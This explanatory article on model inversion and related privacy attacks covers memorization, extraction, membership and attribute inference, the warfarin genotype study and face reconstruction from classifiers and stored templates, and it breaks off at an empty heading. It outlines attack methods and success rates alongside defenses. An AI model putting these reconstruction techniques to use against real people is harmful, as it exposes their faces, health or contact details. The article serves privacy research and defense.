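# Privacy risks of model inversion for individuals: what leaked facial, health or contact details mean for people whose data trained a model

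## How a trained model can reveal the people in its data

Model inversion means working back from a machine-learning model to the data used to train it. This is a privacy problem because much of that data describes people, and an organization that would never publish its customer files may still publish a model trained on them or sell access to it.

If a firm trains a face recognition system on photographs of its staff, an outsider with access to the system may be able to reconstruct a picture of an employee that colleagues would recognize. If a clinic that treats a single disease supplies its patients' records to train a diagnostic model, anyone who can establish that a particular man's record was used learns his diagnosis. A language model trained on billions of web pages can continue a harmless-looking line of text with a stranger's phone number. The picture, the diagnosis and the phone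 number are all personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person.

### Why details of single people stay in a model

Training adjusts a large set of numbers called parameters. A program feeds in a batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The finished model contains only the parameters, not a file of the photographs or records used to train it. Ideally, the parameters hold general patterns, such as how faces differ or which symptoms go with which disease, and nothing about any one example.

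A model trained on a very large dataset has too little room to store most of it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model had to have stored whatever it could predict. Capacity came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper also mentions a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the model's 7 terabytes or so of training text. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models of at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model this large is a stretch, but the model plainly cannot store the average web page intact.

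Morris and colleagues found, however, that any model with enough capacity stored small data sets completely. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, think concern about models memorizing their huge initial training sets word for word is overdone, but they see fine-tuning as a real danger. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialized set, often one that includes users' own data, and the model processes the same records repeatedly. The staff face system and the clinic's model are closer to this case than to web-scale training.

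Memorization, in which a model retains details of particular training records beyond general patterns, is also very uneven. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, a range too wide to determine any individual's risk. Repeated text is an obvious candidate for memorization because every copy pushes the parameters the same way. Unusual records are also candidates, though less obvious ones.

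*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation for why models memorize individual examples. In real data, a few kinds of example are common and many are rare, so any training set contains plenty of one-offs. Suppose a set of scans includes a single patient whose disease looks odd. If the patient represents a small group, more patients like them will turn up once the model is in use, and retaining the correct label for this scan improves accuracy on the whole group. If the patient is an isolated case, retaining the label gains almost nothing. Nobody can tell which is true from one example, so to do well on the small groups, a learning program has to retain the isolated cases too. In Feldman's worked example, with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are one-offs, and a program that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of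 accuracy.

Feldman's proof concerns the labels that a classifier attaches to examples, and it does not follow that a language model will keep the wording of an odd document. Several studies have found just that, though: rare or atypical texts are overrepresented among memorized ones, as the review of earlier work in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) notes. (The same paper finds a pull toward the most common features in image generators, so the rule may not carry over to pictures.)

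The newest evidence on how language models memorize text comes from *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). The study followed passages through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. It counted a passage as memorized if its first 32 tokens led the model to produce the next 32 exactly. When a memorized passage occurred more than five times, the rest of the training data kept pulling the parameters away, so the memory needed constant renewal. Memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer seemed to be stored where other updates hardly affected them. Both kinds diverged from ordinary text within the first 1% of training, which suggests that stopping training a little early would not prevent memorization. The sample was small, with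 32 passages of each kind.

### Inversion, extraction, membership and attributes

In its narrow sense, model inversion means optimizing an input until the model's output matches a target. The model's parameters stay fixed, whereas training adjusts them to fit the examples. To attack the staff face system, an attacker picks an employee and starts from a blank or random image, which the system gives a tiny probability of showing that employee. The attacker then changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the probability until it is close to 1. The result is an image that the system treats as typical of the employee, though it need not match any photograph the firm took.

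Newer attacks use an image generator trained on public pictures to keep the search among realistic faces, according to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024). The first inversion attack, they write, targeted the genetic markers of patients in a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. They use the term "inversion" broadly, for any reconstruction of training data, including methods that induce an image generator to output its own training pictures.

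Training-data extraction means getting a generative model to output a training record word for word or nearly so. For example, someone might type the opening sentence of an old club newsletter, and the model might continue with the treasurer's name and home address as the newsletter printed them. How much a model copies depends heavily on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the outputs of three language models against their complete training text. The longest passage an output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the beginning of a training document, and 13 to 18 when the prompts were natural sentences. With no prompt, or a single common word, the models copied about as much as under attack, or more, in three of four comparisons, but most of that text was duplicated licenses,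 code and templates.

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to give more confident answers on examples they were trained on than on new ones. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) gives two examples of data sets where membership alone is sensitive, one from an addiction-treatment program and one from a mental-health study. An insurer that already holds an applicant's details could test whether they were in the first data set, and a yes would reveal that the applicant had been in the program. An early demonstration, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), reached over 70% accuracy on hospital discharge records from Texas.

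A model that resists extraction can still be vulnerable to membership inference, which tests whether a given passage was in the training data. In some runs by Morris and colleagues, nobody could extract a single training passage, yet membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. Larger training sets make membership inference harder too. For language models trained on the amounts of text now typical, they predict that a simple test of this kind will do no better than chance on the average passage.

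Attribute inference means using a model and known details about a person to work out a hidden one. For example, a landlord might know a tenant's age, job and yearly medical bills, and want to know whether the tenant smokes. With a model that predicts medical bills from age, job and smoking status, the landlord can enter "smoker" and "non-smoker" in turn and see which gives a prediction closer to the real bill. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, class this as partial inversion because the attacker recovers one field of a record instead of the whole record.

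### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can see a model's internal parameters as well as its outputs, as can anyone who downloads an openly published model. The attacker can then calculate exactly how each small change to an input would shift the output, information that an attack on a face system needs at every step. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs and has to estimate those shifts by trial and error.

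Model outputs vary widely in how much they reveal. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes services that return only a decision, such as whether to unlock a door, from services that return a probability for every possible answer. Others return an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. In face recognition, this list is called a face template.

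Oksuz and colleagues think the term "black box" obscures how much a service can reveal about its model. They reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, the additional output some services provide to show why a model made a decision. In one experiment they cite, ten queries were enough to copy an image classifier to 95% accuracy when each answer included the model's sensitivity to every pixel, compared with 1,000 queries when answers included only the verdict. An attacker can use a good copy to help mount membership or inversion attacks, so keeping the parameters secret does not necessarily stop a determined customer from learning a lot about the model.

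### The baseline guess

A correct inference about someone doesn't by itself show that a model leaked their data, whatever access the attacker has. A landlord who uses a model to infer that a tenant smokes may be right simply because most people of that age and job smoke. A claim of a leak therefore needs a baseline for comparison, usually what an attacker could infer about the person if the model had never trained on their record.

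*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attackers who had a trained model with an attacker who had none and relied on imputation, which means filling in a missing field from general patterns. Using hospital data from Texas, each attacker picked the 100 patients it judged most likely to be Hispanic, after learning from a larger or smaller set of comparable records. The share of correct picks was as follows.

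| Attacker | 5,000 comparable records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker who already knew the population well gained almost nothing from the model. One who knew little gained a lot, especially with white-box access, but much of the gain was knowledge about Texan patients in general. In three of four settings, three of the black-box attacks that Jayaraman and Evans tested were less accurate overall than always guessing the most common value. But their own white-box attack confidently identified some people with the sensitive value whom imputation would have missed.

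Comparing an attack with one that doesn't use the model shows whether the model helps the attacker. Whether a person lost anything by being in the training data is a separate question, and answering it requires retraining the model without their record. Feldman defines memorization as the probability that the model gets an example right after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Jayaraman and Evans found that most of the earlier attribute attacks worked equally well on people inside and outside the training data. When an attack works equally well either way, withdrawing a person's record would change nothing. Differential privacy would not help either, because it limits how much one person's record can change a computation's output but leaves general patterns in place. The result can still be called a privacy harm, since a stranger ends up with a good guess about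 an intimate fact, but no individual can opt out of it.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. They found that when a model reproduced an email address, the prompt had usually nearly spelled it out, for instance by including the owner's name when the address followed a common pattern. Many of the phone numbers they recovered came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, such as a fax number one or two digits away.

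### Memory, live lookup and invention

Users usually cannot see where a personal detail in a chatbot's answer came from. It may come from the model's parameters or from a web page that the chatbot fetched a moment earlier. Mireshghallah and Li describe the model in the second case as a search engine rather than a data store. They show an example in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Taking down the page would cut off that route, but a detail held in the parameters would remain.

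The remaining possibility is that the model invented the detail. A language model can produce a string with the form of a phone number whether or not it has stored one, and because so many possible numbers are in use, some invented numbers will belong to real people. Morris and colleagues note that users can coax a language model into outputting almost any string, so the output alone does not prove that the model memorized it. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, extends this point to reconstructed images, since an attacker without the training data has no objective criterion for deciding whether a plausible picture was ever in it. Barmina and colleagues could check whether details came from the training data only because the developers of their three models had published all of it, which most developers do not do. A failed extraction does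 not prove that a record is absent either, because a record that one method cannot extract may still be stored in the model.

### When a leak does harm

Where a leaked detail came from matters less to the person concerned than what happens to it next. A leak harms someone only if the detail is correct or believed, can be linked to them, and reaches someone who can use it.

Domingo-Ferrer doubts that attacks on models often reveal information about an identifiable person, and gives the example of a woman curious about her neighbor. She knows the neighbor's age, job and postcode, and membership inference tells her that a record with those values was in the training data. Unless the data cover the entire population, the record may belong to somebody else with the same values, so the neighbor can plausibly deny being in the data. If several records match and their incomes differ, she has not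 learned the neighbor's income either. This is a fair account of what certainty requires, but an inference can do harm without it. An employer who half believes that an applicant has been through addiction treatment can turn the applicant down without proof, even if the inference is wrong. The argument also hardly applies to a phone number, which anyone can check by dialing it.

The last condition depends on who is using the model. A user who sees a stranger's phone number in an answer about plumbing will probably ignore it, but a former partner who has been looking for that number will not. Even a trivial detail can do damage if the wrong person sees it. Mireshghallah and Li chose the cat's name because websites ask for a pet's name when someone wants to reset a password.

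## The warfarin dosing model and its patients' genes

Model inversion got its name from an attack on a formula for choosing warfarin doses. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* whether someone who knew a patient's dose could use the formula in reverse to infer something about the patient's genes, which is a form of attribute inference. The model is small enough to follow every step, but researchers still disagree about whether it leaked anything.

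### The drug and the formula

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it mainly to prevent strokes, for instance in people with an irregular heartbeat. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors have usually started everyone on the same dose and adjusted it over weeks or months of clinic visits.

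Two genes explain much of the difference in how much warfarin patients need. VKORC1 affects how the body recycles vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and CYP2C9 affects how the body breaks down warfarin. Everyone has two copies of each gene, and the combination is their genotype. At the spot in VKORC1 that the study used, each copy is either G or A, so a person's genotype is G/G, A/G or A/A. For CYP2C9, the study used three variants, which give six possible genotypes.

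The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium pooled patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression to them. This formula starts from a fixed number and adds or subtracts an amount for each fact about the patient, here age, height, weight, race, other medicines and the two genes. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted their own version to 2,644 of the patients and kept another 853 for testing. The consortium's records are public in de-identified form, so the experiment exposed no secret data. The researchers used the records as a stand-in for similar data that hospitals keep private while publishing the formulas derived from it.

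### Running the formula backwards

The attacker in the study has the formula and the patient's stable dose, which a relative who fills the pill box would know. The attacker also knows how common each genotype is and how far off the formula's predictions usually are, since researchers often publish both. In one version of the attack, the attacker otherwise knows only the patient's age group, race, height and weight. In the other, the attacker knows everything in the record except the genotype.

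Like the landlord testing "smoker" and "non-smoker", the attacker enters each genotype in turn and scores it by how close the predicted dose comes to the real one. A rare genotype needs stronger evidence than a common one, so the attacker multiplies each score by the genotype's frequency. This is Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \text{dose, known facts}) \;\propto\; P(g) \times P(\text{dose} \mid g, \text{known facts})$$

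Here *g* is a genotype and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the genotype's frequency, and the second comes from the formula and its usual error. If another fact is missing, such as whether the patient takes a certain medicine, the attacker also tries each of its possible values and adds up the weighted scores.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A patient's settled dose is 20 mg a week, and the formula is typically off by 10 mg. "Fit" is the height of a bell curve, which equals 1 when the prediction matches the real dose exactly.

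| Genotype | Frequency | Predicted weekly dose | Fit to 20 mg | Frequency × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 35% | 42 mg | 0.089 | 0.031 | 7% |
| A/G | 40% | 32 mg | 0.487 | 0.195 | 41% |
| A/A | 25% | 22 mg | 0.980 | 0.245 | 52% |

Knowing the dose changes the attacker's best guess from A/G to A/A, though that guess will still be wrong almost half the time.

Fredrikson and colleagues proved that this method makes the fewest mistakes on average for an attacker who has only these facts and therefore treats a patient's traits as independent. Jayaraman and Evans call independence a very strong assumption because real traits tend to be correlated.

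### How often it was right

The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype of up to 58% of patients, while always guessing the most common genotype would have been right for 36%. The researchers also trained a model on the same records solely to predict genotype, and it was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. The attack beat that model on a second measure, which gives no credit for always guessing the most common answer.

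The attack failed for CYP2C9. About 75% of patients have the most common combination of variants, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model was right more often than guessing that combination every time.

However, 36% is a low baseline. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, found that some prominent attacks on anonymized data overstated the risk because they lacked a correct baseline for statistical inference. The warfarin study has a version of this problem. VKORC1 variants are far more common in some populations than in others, so a guesser who knew only the patient's race would probably do much better than 36%.

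### What it cost to hide the gene

Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise to a computation. Its limit on the influence of one person's record has an exact form. Take two data sets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one patient's row, and any set S of possible results. A randomized procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

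Under differential privacy, changing one patient's row can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. The factor is about 1.3 when ε is 0.25, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 148 when ε is 5. When ε is 20, it is about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice.

Fredrikson and colleagues tried two ways of making the warfarin formula private. One adds noise to the quantity that the regression minimizes. The other creates a noisy, synthetic set of patients and fits the formula to them. With each method, they built 100 models at each of five privacy budgets from 0.25 to 100.

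The first method stopped the attack when ε was 1 or less. At those values, the attack did no better on patients in the data than on patients outside it, and at ε = 1 it beat simple guessing on VKORC1 by only about 5 points. As ε approached 20, the attack worked almost as well as on the ordinary formula. The synthetic patients leaked more information at every ε, so two systems with the same ε can differ in how much they reveal about people.

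To find out how the noise would affect patients, the researchers ran a simulated clinical trial. They drew patients from the 853 kept for testing and simulated three starting doses for each: the standard 10 mg a day, one from the ordinary formula, and one from a private formula. A mathematical model of the body's response to warfarin generated each patient's clotting readings over 90 days, while the simulation adjusted the dose by the rules that clinics use. The researchers used these readings to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

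None of the five privacy budgets (ε) both stopped the attack and improved on giving everyone the same starting dose. When ε was 5 or less, the private formulas generally did worse than the fixed dose, with up to 1.26 times the risk of death or another bad outcome. When ε was 20 or more, they did somewhat better than the fixed dose but gave little protection.

The patients in this trial were simulated, and better ways of adding noise may exist. According to the paper, randomized trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improved dosing. A clinic worried about the formula could therefore have kept the fixed dose, which does not use genetic information and so reveals none.

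Privacy and dosing conflicted sharply because the attacker and the doctor both rely on the gene's effect on the dose. Differential privacy probably hid this general pattern only because, with 2,644 patients, the noise had to be large enough to blur it. Jayaraman and Evans got a different result with 50,000 training records. On hospital data, a privacy budget of 1 cut their model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, yet their white-box attack picked out Hispanic patients about as well as before. On census data, the model kept its accuracy and the attack became slightly more precise.

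### Leak or science

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, rejected the idea that inferences of this kind breach anyone's privacy. Jayaraman and Evans cite his 2016 post "Statistical inference considered harmful" for the view that such inferences are simply science. *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques* (Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer, 2016) reports that in another post that year, he distinguished secrets people can keep by withholding their data from facts others can infer about them from data sets they were never in.

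A warfarin patient's genotype is mostly an inferable fact, because a person who needs an unusually low dose is more likely to carry the A variant, whether or not the consortium ever saw their record. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* points out that model inversion in general follows the same procedure whether or not a record was in the training data.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) illustrate the argument with smoking in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, based on research that was finished before he was born and so could not have used his data. They were defending the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy. Critics had found that they could still use the protected figures to predict voters' ethnicity from surname and neighborhood,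 and Bun and colleagues replied that protected data are supposed to preserve such patterns.

Counting every such inference as a breach would also be impractical. An older ideal in statistics was that a database should let nobody learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. As Fredrikson and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) gives an example for models. If training uncovers a strong link between people's visible features and a genetic risk of disease, anyone who knows of the link can use it to estimate a person's risk by looking at them.

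Jayaraman and Evans accept part of this. Where the general pattern is already public, they see no added risk in releasing a model that contains it. But often it is not public, and then the model gives an attacker knowledge that would otherwise have been hard to get. Acs and colleagues also accept that inferences about groups can do harm, and want an ethics committee to review releases for that reason. (European law, which protects any information relating to an identifiable person, may draw the line elsewhere.)

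By Jayaraman and Evans's standard, the warfarin formula added little risk. By early 2013, more than 50 papers had looked for ways to predict the dose from these genes, and the consortium's own records were available to researchers. An unpublished model linking a little-studied gene to a stigmatized disease would illustrate the danger much better. Jayaraman and Evans tested a successor that had outperformed the warfarin attack, rather than the original. The successor was among the attacks that usually did worse than always guessing the most common value.

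### Were the patients in the data worse off?

Fredrikson and colleagues found that the attack worked better on the patients whose records had produced the formula than on other patients, which answers the objection that it works on anybody. Its accuracy on VKORC1 was 3 percentage points higher for these patients than for the 853 others, and its accuracy on CYP2C9 was 1.5 points higher. The researchers repeated the comparison 100 times with different divisions of the patients, and the attack was still more accurate on average for those whose records were used to build the formula (p < 0.01). *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), on data protection law, also holds that attackers recover details more accurately for people in the training data.

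Two of the warfarin researchers, Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later used this gap to measure a leak. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which they co-wrote, subtracts the attacker's success on people outside the training data from the success on people in it.

On this measure, the warfarin leak shrinks from 22 percentage points to 3. If the attack guessed correctly for 58% of the patients whose data trained the model, it did so for roughly 55% of other patients, which is the proper baseline. The 3-point difference is about 80 of the 2,644 patients in the training data.

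Even 3 points is surprisingly large for such a simple model. Yeom and colleagues derived a formula for the gap in the case of two equally common genotypes. It depends on how strongly the gene affects the prediction and on how much larger the model's errors are for new patients than for its own. If the errors on new patients are 1% larger, the gap is at most about a quarter of a percentage point. A gap of 3 points requires errors about 13% larger. A regression with around 20 coefficients, fitted to 2,644 patients, should have errors only about 1% larger on new patients, since it has little room to store anyone's record. (The far bigger models that hospitals now train are another matter.)

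This check is rough, because VKORC1 has three genotypes and they are not equally common, but the mismatch is about tenfold. Chance may account for part of it, since with 853 outsiders it can easily move the measured accuracy by a point or two. The 100 repetitions make it unlikely that chance explains the whole gap, but Fredrikson and colleagues did not report the average gap across them.

Acs and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one infers a person's hidden detail, deletes that person's record, rebuilds the published data, and checks whether the inference changes. Nobody did this for individual warfarin patients, but Jayaraman and Evans did something close with their hospital data. In an average run, their white-box attack correctly flagged about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have missed. After they removed those patients' records and retrained the model, about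 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. If the exposure had come from the patients' own records, nearly all 39 should have escaped it.

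## Faces reconstructed from face recognition systems

The warfarin attack tried each of three genotypes in turn, but nobody could test every possible picture of a face. Even a small black-and-white photograph has about 10,000 pixels, each with its own shade of gray. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart avoided this problem in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* by starting from a blank picture and improving it step by step.

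### A face from a name

The researchers trained three face classifiers on a public collection of 400 photographs, ten each of 40 people. Each classifier takes a picture and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every one of the 40 names. The attacker knows a name, wants the face, and looks for the image *x* that minimizes

$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

where *f* is the classifier's confidence that *x* shows the named person. Against the simplest classifier, a search took 1.4 seconds on average. Against the other two, which had extra layers of processing, it took about 12 and 22 minutes.

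To test whether the reconstructions were recognizable, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and had to pick the matching person or answer that none matched. The target's photograph was never one of the training pictures, so workers could not succeed by spotting a near-copy.

With the simplest classifier, workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the target was in the line-up they picked the right face up to 87% of the time. Random guessing among the six possible answers would have been right about 17% of the time. The paper's highest figure, close to 95%, covers only "skilled" workers. The researchers defined skill partly as getting at least 75% of answers right, so that figure was bound to be high.

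The two more complex classifiers recognized people more accurately, but the faces recovered from them were fainter and blurrier, and workers were worse at identifying people from those images. These results suggested that complex networks are harder to invert.

### Searching among realistic faces

The 2015 method fails on modern networks. In *The Secret Revealer* (2019), Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried it on three deep networks trained on photographs of 1,000 celebrities. A separate face classifier recognized the intended person in about 0% of the results. The method had produced meaningless patterns that the attacked networks still labeled with the right name. Very few possible arrangements of pixels are faces, and training on faces does not teach a network to reject the others.

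Zhang and colleagues therefore restricted the search to pictures that look like faces. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two programs trained against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture, and the other program tries to tell these pictures from real photographs. After training on public photographs, the generator produces a plausible face from almost any list, and changing the numbers changes the face. The attacker then searches for the best list instead of the best pixels:

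$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \big[\, L_{\text{real}}(z) - \lambda \log C(G(z)) \,\big]$$

Here *G(z)* is the face that the generator makes from the list *z*, and *C* is the attacked network's confidence that this face is the target. *L* is a penalty for pictures that look artificial, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the confidence.

None of the 1,000 targets appeared in the public photographs, yet the separate classifier put the right name first for 28%, 44% and 46% of the reconstructions from the three networks. Without the attacked network, the generator scored 0%, so the identities must have come from the attacked networks. An attacker who already had a blurred photograph of the target did slightly better, at 43% to 51%. Sharpening the photograph without the network scored 6%. Blurring is a common way to hide people's identities, so this result also concerns people whose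 photographs have been published in blurred form.

Differential privacy gave little protection in the same study. The researchers could not train a useful face recognition model with it, so they tested it on handwritten digits, where the attack still worked at a privacy budget of 0.1. Standard differential privacy limits the influence of any one picture, but inversion recovers what all the pictures under one label have in common, and in a face classifier those pictures all show the same person.

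Zhang and colleagues tailored their generator to the network under attack. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues showed in *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) that an attacker can download a ready-made face generator and reuse it against many networks, which takes much less work. They compare the attacker to a sketch artist who draws a face from what the model has learned. The attacker tries to recover features such as hair color or the distance between the eyes, not the original photograph with its background and clothing, which the generator may be unable to produce.

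Even a perfect search can recover only what the classifier has learned, and a classifier needs to learn only enough to tell apart the people it was trained on. If only one man in a 40-person firm has a beard, the search might return a bearded face that isn't his. Struppek and colleagues show three quite different faces that one classifier identified as the same target with confidence scores close to 1, though none of them resembles the target. An attacker who has never seen the target cannot tell whether a reconstructed face is accurate.

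### How many reconstructions are likenesses

Few researchers can have human judges check thousands of reconstructed faces, so most follow Zhang and colleagues and use a second classifier, also trained to recognize the people in the private photographs. A reconstruction counts as a success if this classifier identifies it as the intended person. Several recent attacks score above 90% on this test.

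Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that many of these successes look nothing like the target. They replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model from Google, and asked it whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. In a trial on real photographs, Gemini accepted 94% of true matches and 4% of false ones. The researchers also report that its judgments agree well with people's.

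They rescored 27 combinations of attack, network and picture collection, one of which involved dog breeds. After rescoring, no combination reached 80%, and the score for the attack by Struppek and colleagues fell from 91% to 28% on one network. In one case where the generator had learned from faces in museum artworks, the score dropped from 72.5% to 1.6%. That is below Gemini's rate of false matches, so the attack may have recovered no likenesses.

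The search favors pictures that raise the first classifier's confidence, and some of them do not resemble the target. A second classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task tends to make the same mistakes, which inflates the scores. Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a second classifier the reconstructions that did not resemble their targets. It accepted 89% of them, but only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers that the researchers had labelled with random names.

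Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker's public photographs resemble the private ones. In attacks on networks trained on one celebrity collection, 66% to 80% of reconstructions passed Gemini's check when the generator had learned from other pictures in that collection, compared with 36% to 55% when it had learned from a different collection. The lower range is probably closer to what an outsider could achieve, because an outsider seldom has pictures taken and cropped in the same way.

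The standard test can also make leaks look smaller than they are. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, point out that researchers usually test a defense against one published attack with fixed settings, so a defense can pass simply because it upsets those settings. They adjusted how the attack by Struppek and colleagues measures its progress and how large its steps are, then scored it in the usual way. Its success rate rose for 25 of the 26 pairings of network and picture collection that they tried with one network design. Against one defense, it rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

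A second classifier, trained on deliberately distorted images, then rescored the original attack's pictures. Training on such images pushes a network to rely on features that people can see. The score for pictures reconstructed from an undefended network fell from 82% to 46%, while the score for those from a network that had itself trained on distorted images rose from 43% to 90%. Networks trained this way are harder to trick, but they also seem to reveal more recognizable faces.

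Both papers ran the attack on the same network design, ResNet-152, trained without a defense on the same collection of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub:

| Study | Attack | Scored by | Counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Original | Second classifier | 87% |
| Ho and colleagues | Original | Gemini, comparing with photographs | 30% |
| Smith and colleagues | Original | Second classifier | 82% |
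| Smith and colleagues | Original | Second classifier trained on distorted images | 46% |
| Smith and colleagues | Adjusted | Second classifier | 97% |

The two criticisms are compatible. Something like three to five in ten unadjusted reconstructions from this network probably resembled the target. A more careful attacker would do better, but the 97% doesn't show how much better, because it comes from the kind of scoring that Ho and colleagues discredit. Some of the gain looks real, because the adjusted pictures were also closer to the targets' actual photographs as measured by a separate face recognition network.

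### Stored templates

All the people in these experiments had their own label in a classifier that had trained on their photographs. Most modern face recognition works differently. A developer trains a network once, usually on public photographs, to turn any face into a template. When someone enrolls, the system stores that person's template. At the next login it makes a new template from the camera image and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

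$$S(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} \;\ge\; \tau$$

The score is 1 when templates *a* and *b* point in the same direction, and the system accepts the person if the score reaches the threshold τ.

An attacker with a stolen template can search for a face whose template is almost identical. This is called template inversion, and it can expose anyone enrolled in the system, including people whose pictures were not used to train the network. The attacker uses the network to read the stored template, so the leak doesn't depend on the network having memorized anyone. People are therefore protected if the operator deletes their template before a breach, but not by keeping their photographs out of the training data.

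Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, used a diffusion model for such an attack. This is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in stages. The attack takes the few generated faces whose templates are closest to the stolen one and adjusts them until the match is nearly perfect. It stops there because further adjustment fits the picture to the attacked system but reduces its likeness to the person.

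Wang and colleagues attacked four face recognition systems, two of them designed to resist inversion. Each attack used only one system, but the researchers tested the reconstructions on all four, counting a success when a reconstruction matched other photographs of the same person. Averaged over the four systems, success rates ranged from 75% to 95%. For attacks on the two systems designed to resist inversion, the averages were 84% to 93%. FaceNet, the oldest of the four and not designed to resist inversion, resisted the attacks best.

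Ten people also judged reconstructions from one of the resistant systems. They said that 71.5% of the faces from one picture collection showed the target. When they had to pick the target from three people the researchers had chosen to be hard to tell apart, they were right about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten judges is a small sample, but their answers suggest that template inversion produces real likenesses more often than classifier inversion does. This makes sense because a template describes a face in detail, while a classifier's score shows only how well a picture fits a name.

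*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) cites other researchers' reports of success rates above 90% on unprotected templates. Encrypting the templates does not help if the thief also takes the key. Websites protect passwords by storing a scrambled version, scrambling whatever the user types, and checking that the two are identical. This fails for faces because two photographs of one face never give identical templates. A fuzzy extractor is a scrambling method that tolerates small differences, using an extra value stored alongside the result.

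Prabhakar and colleagues found that in earlier fuzzy extractors suited to face templates, this extra value reveals part of the template. Their attack recovered a matching face more than 60% of the time. They propose a replacement that withstood every attack they tried, and prove it secure assuming that templates vary enough from person to person.

An attacker may not need the template. In *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical service that lets users upload a picture and returns a score for how closely it matches an enrolled person. They reconstructed color portraits from these scores alone, using about 40,000 queries per face.

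The researchers tested the reconstructions on pairs of photographs, some showing one person twice and some showing two people. They replaced one picture in each same-person pair with a reconstruction. The attacked system sorted 99.8% of the pairs correctly, the same rate as with real photographs. A different system sorted 92.2% correctly, down from 99.2% with real photographs. These percentages overstate the share of faces recovered because they include the pairs of different people, which contain no reconstructions. A service could block this attack by limiting how many pictures a user may test against one account.

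### What a recovered face allows

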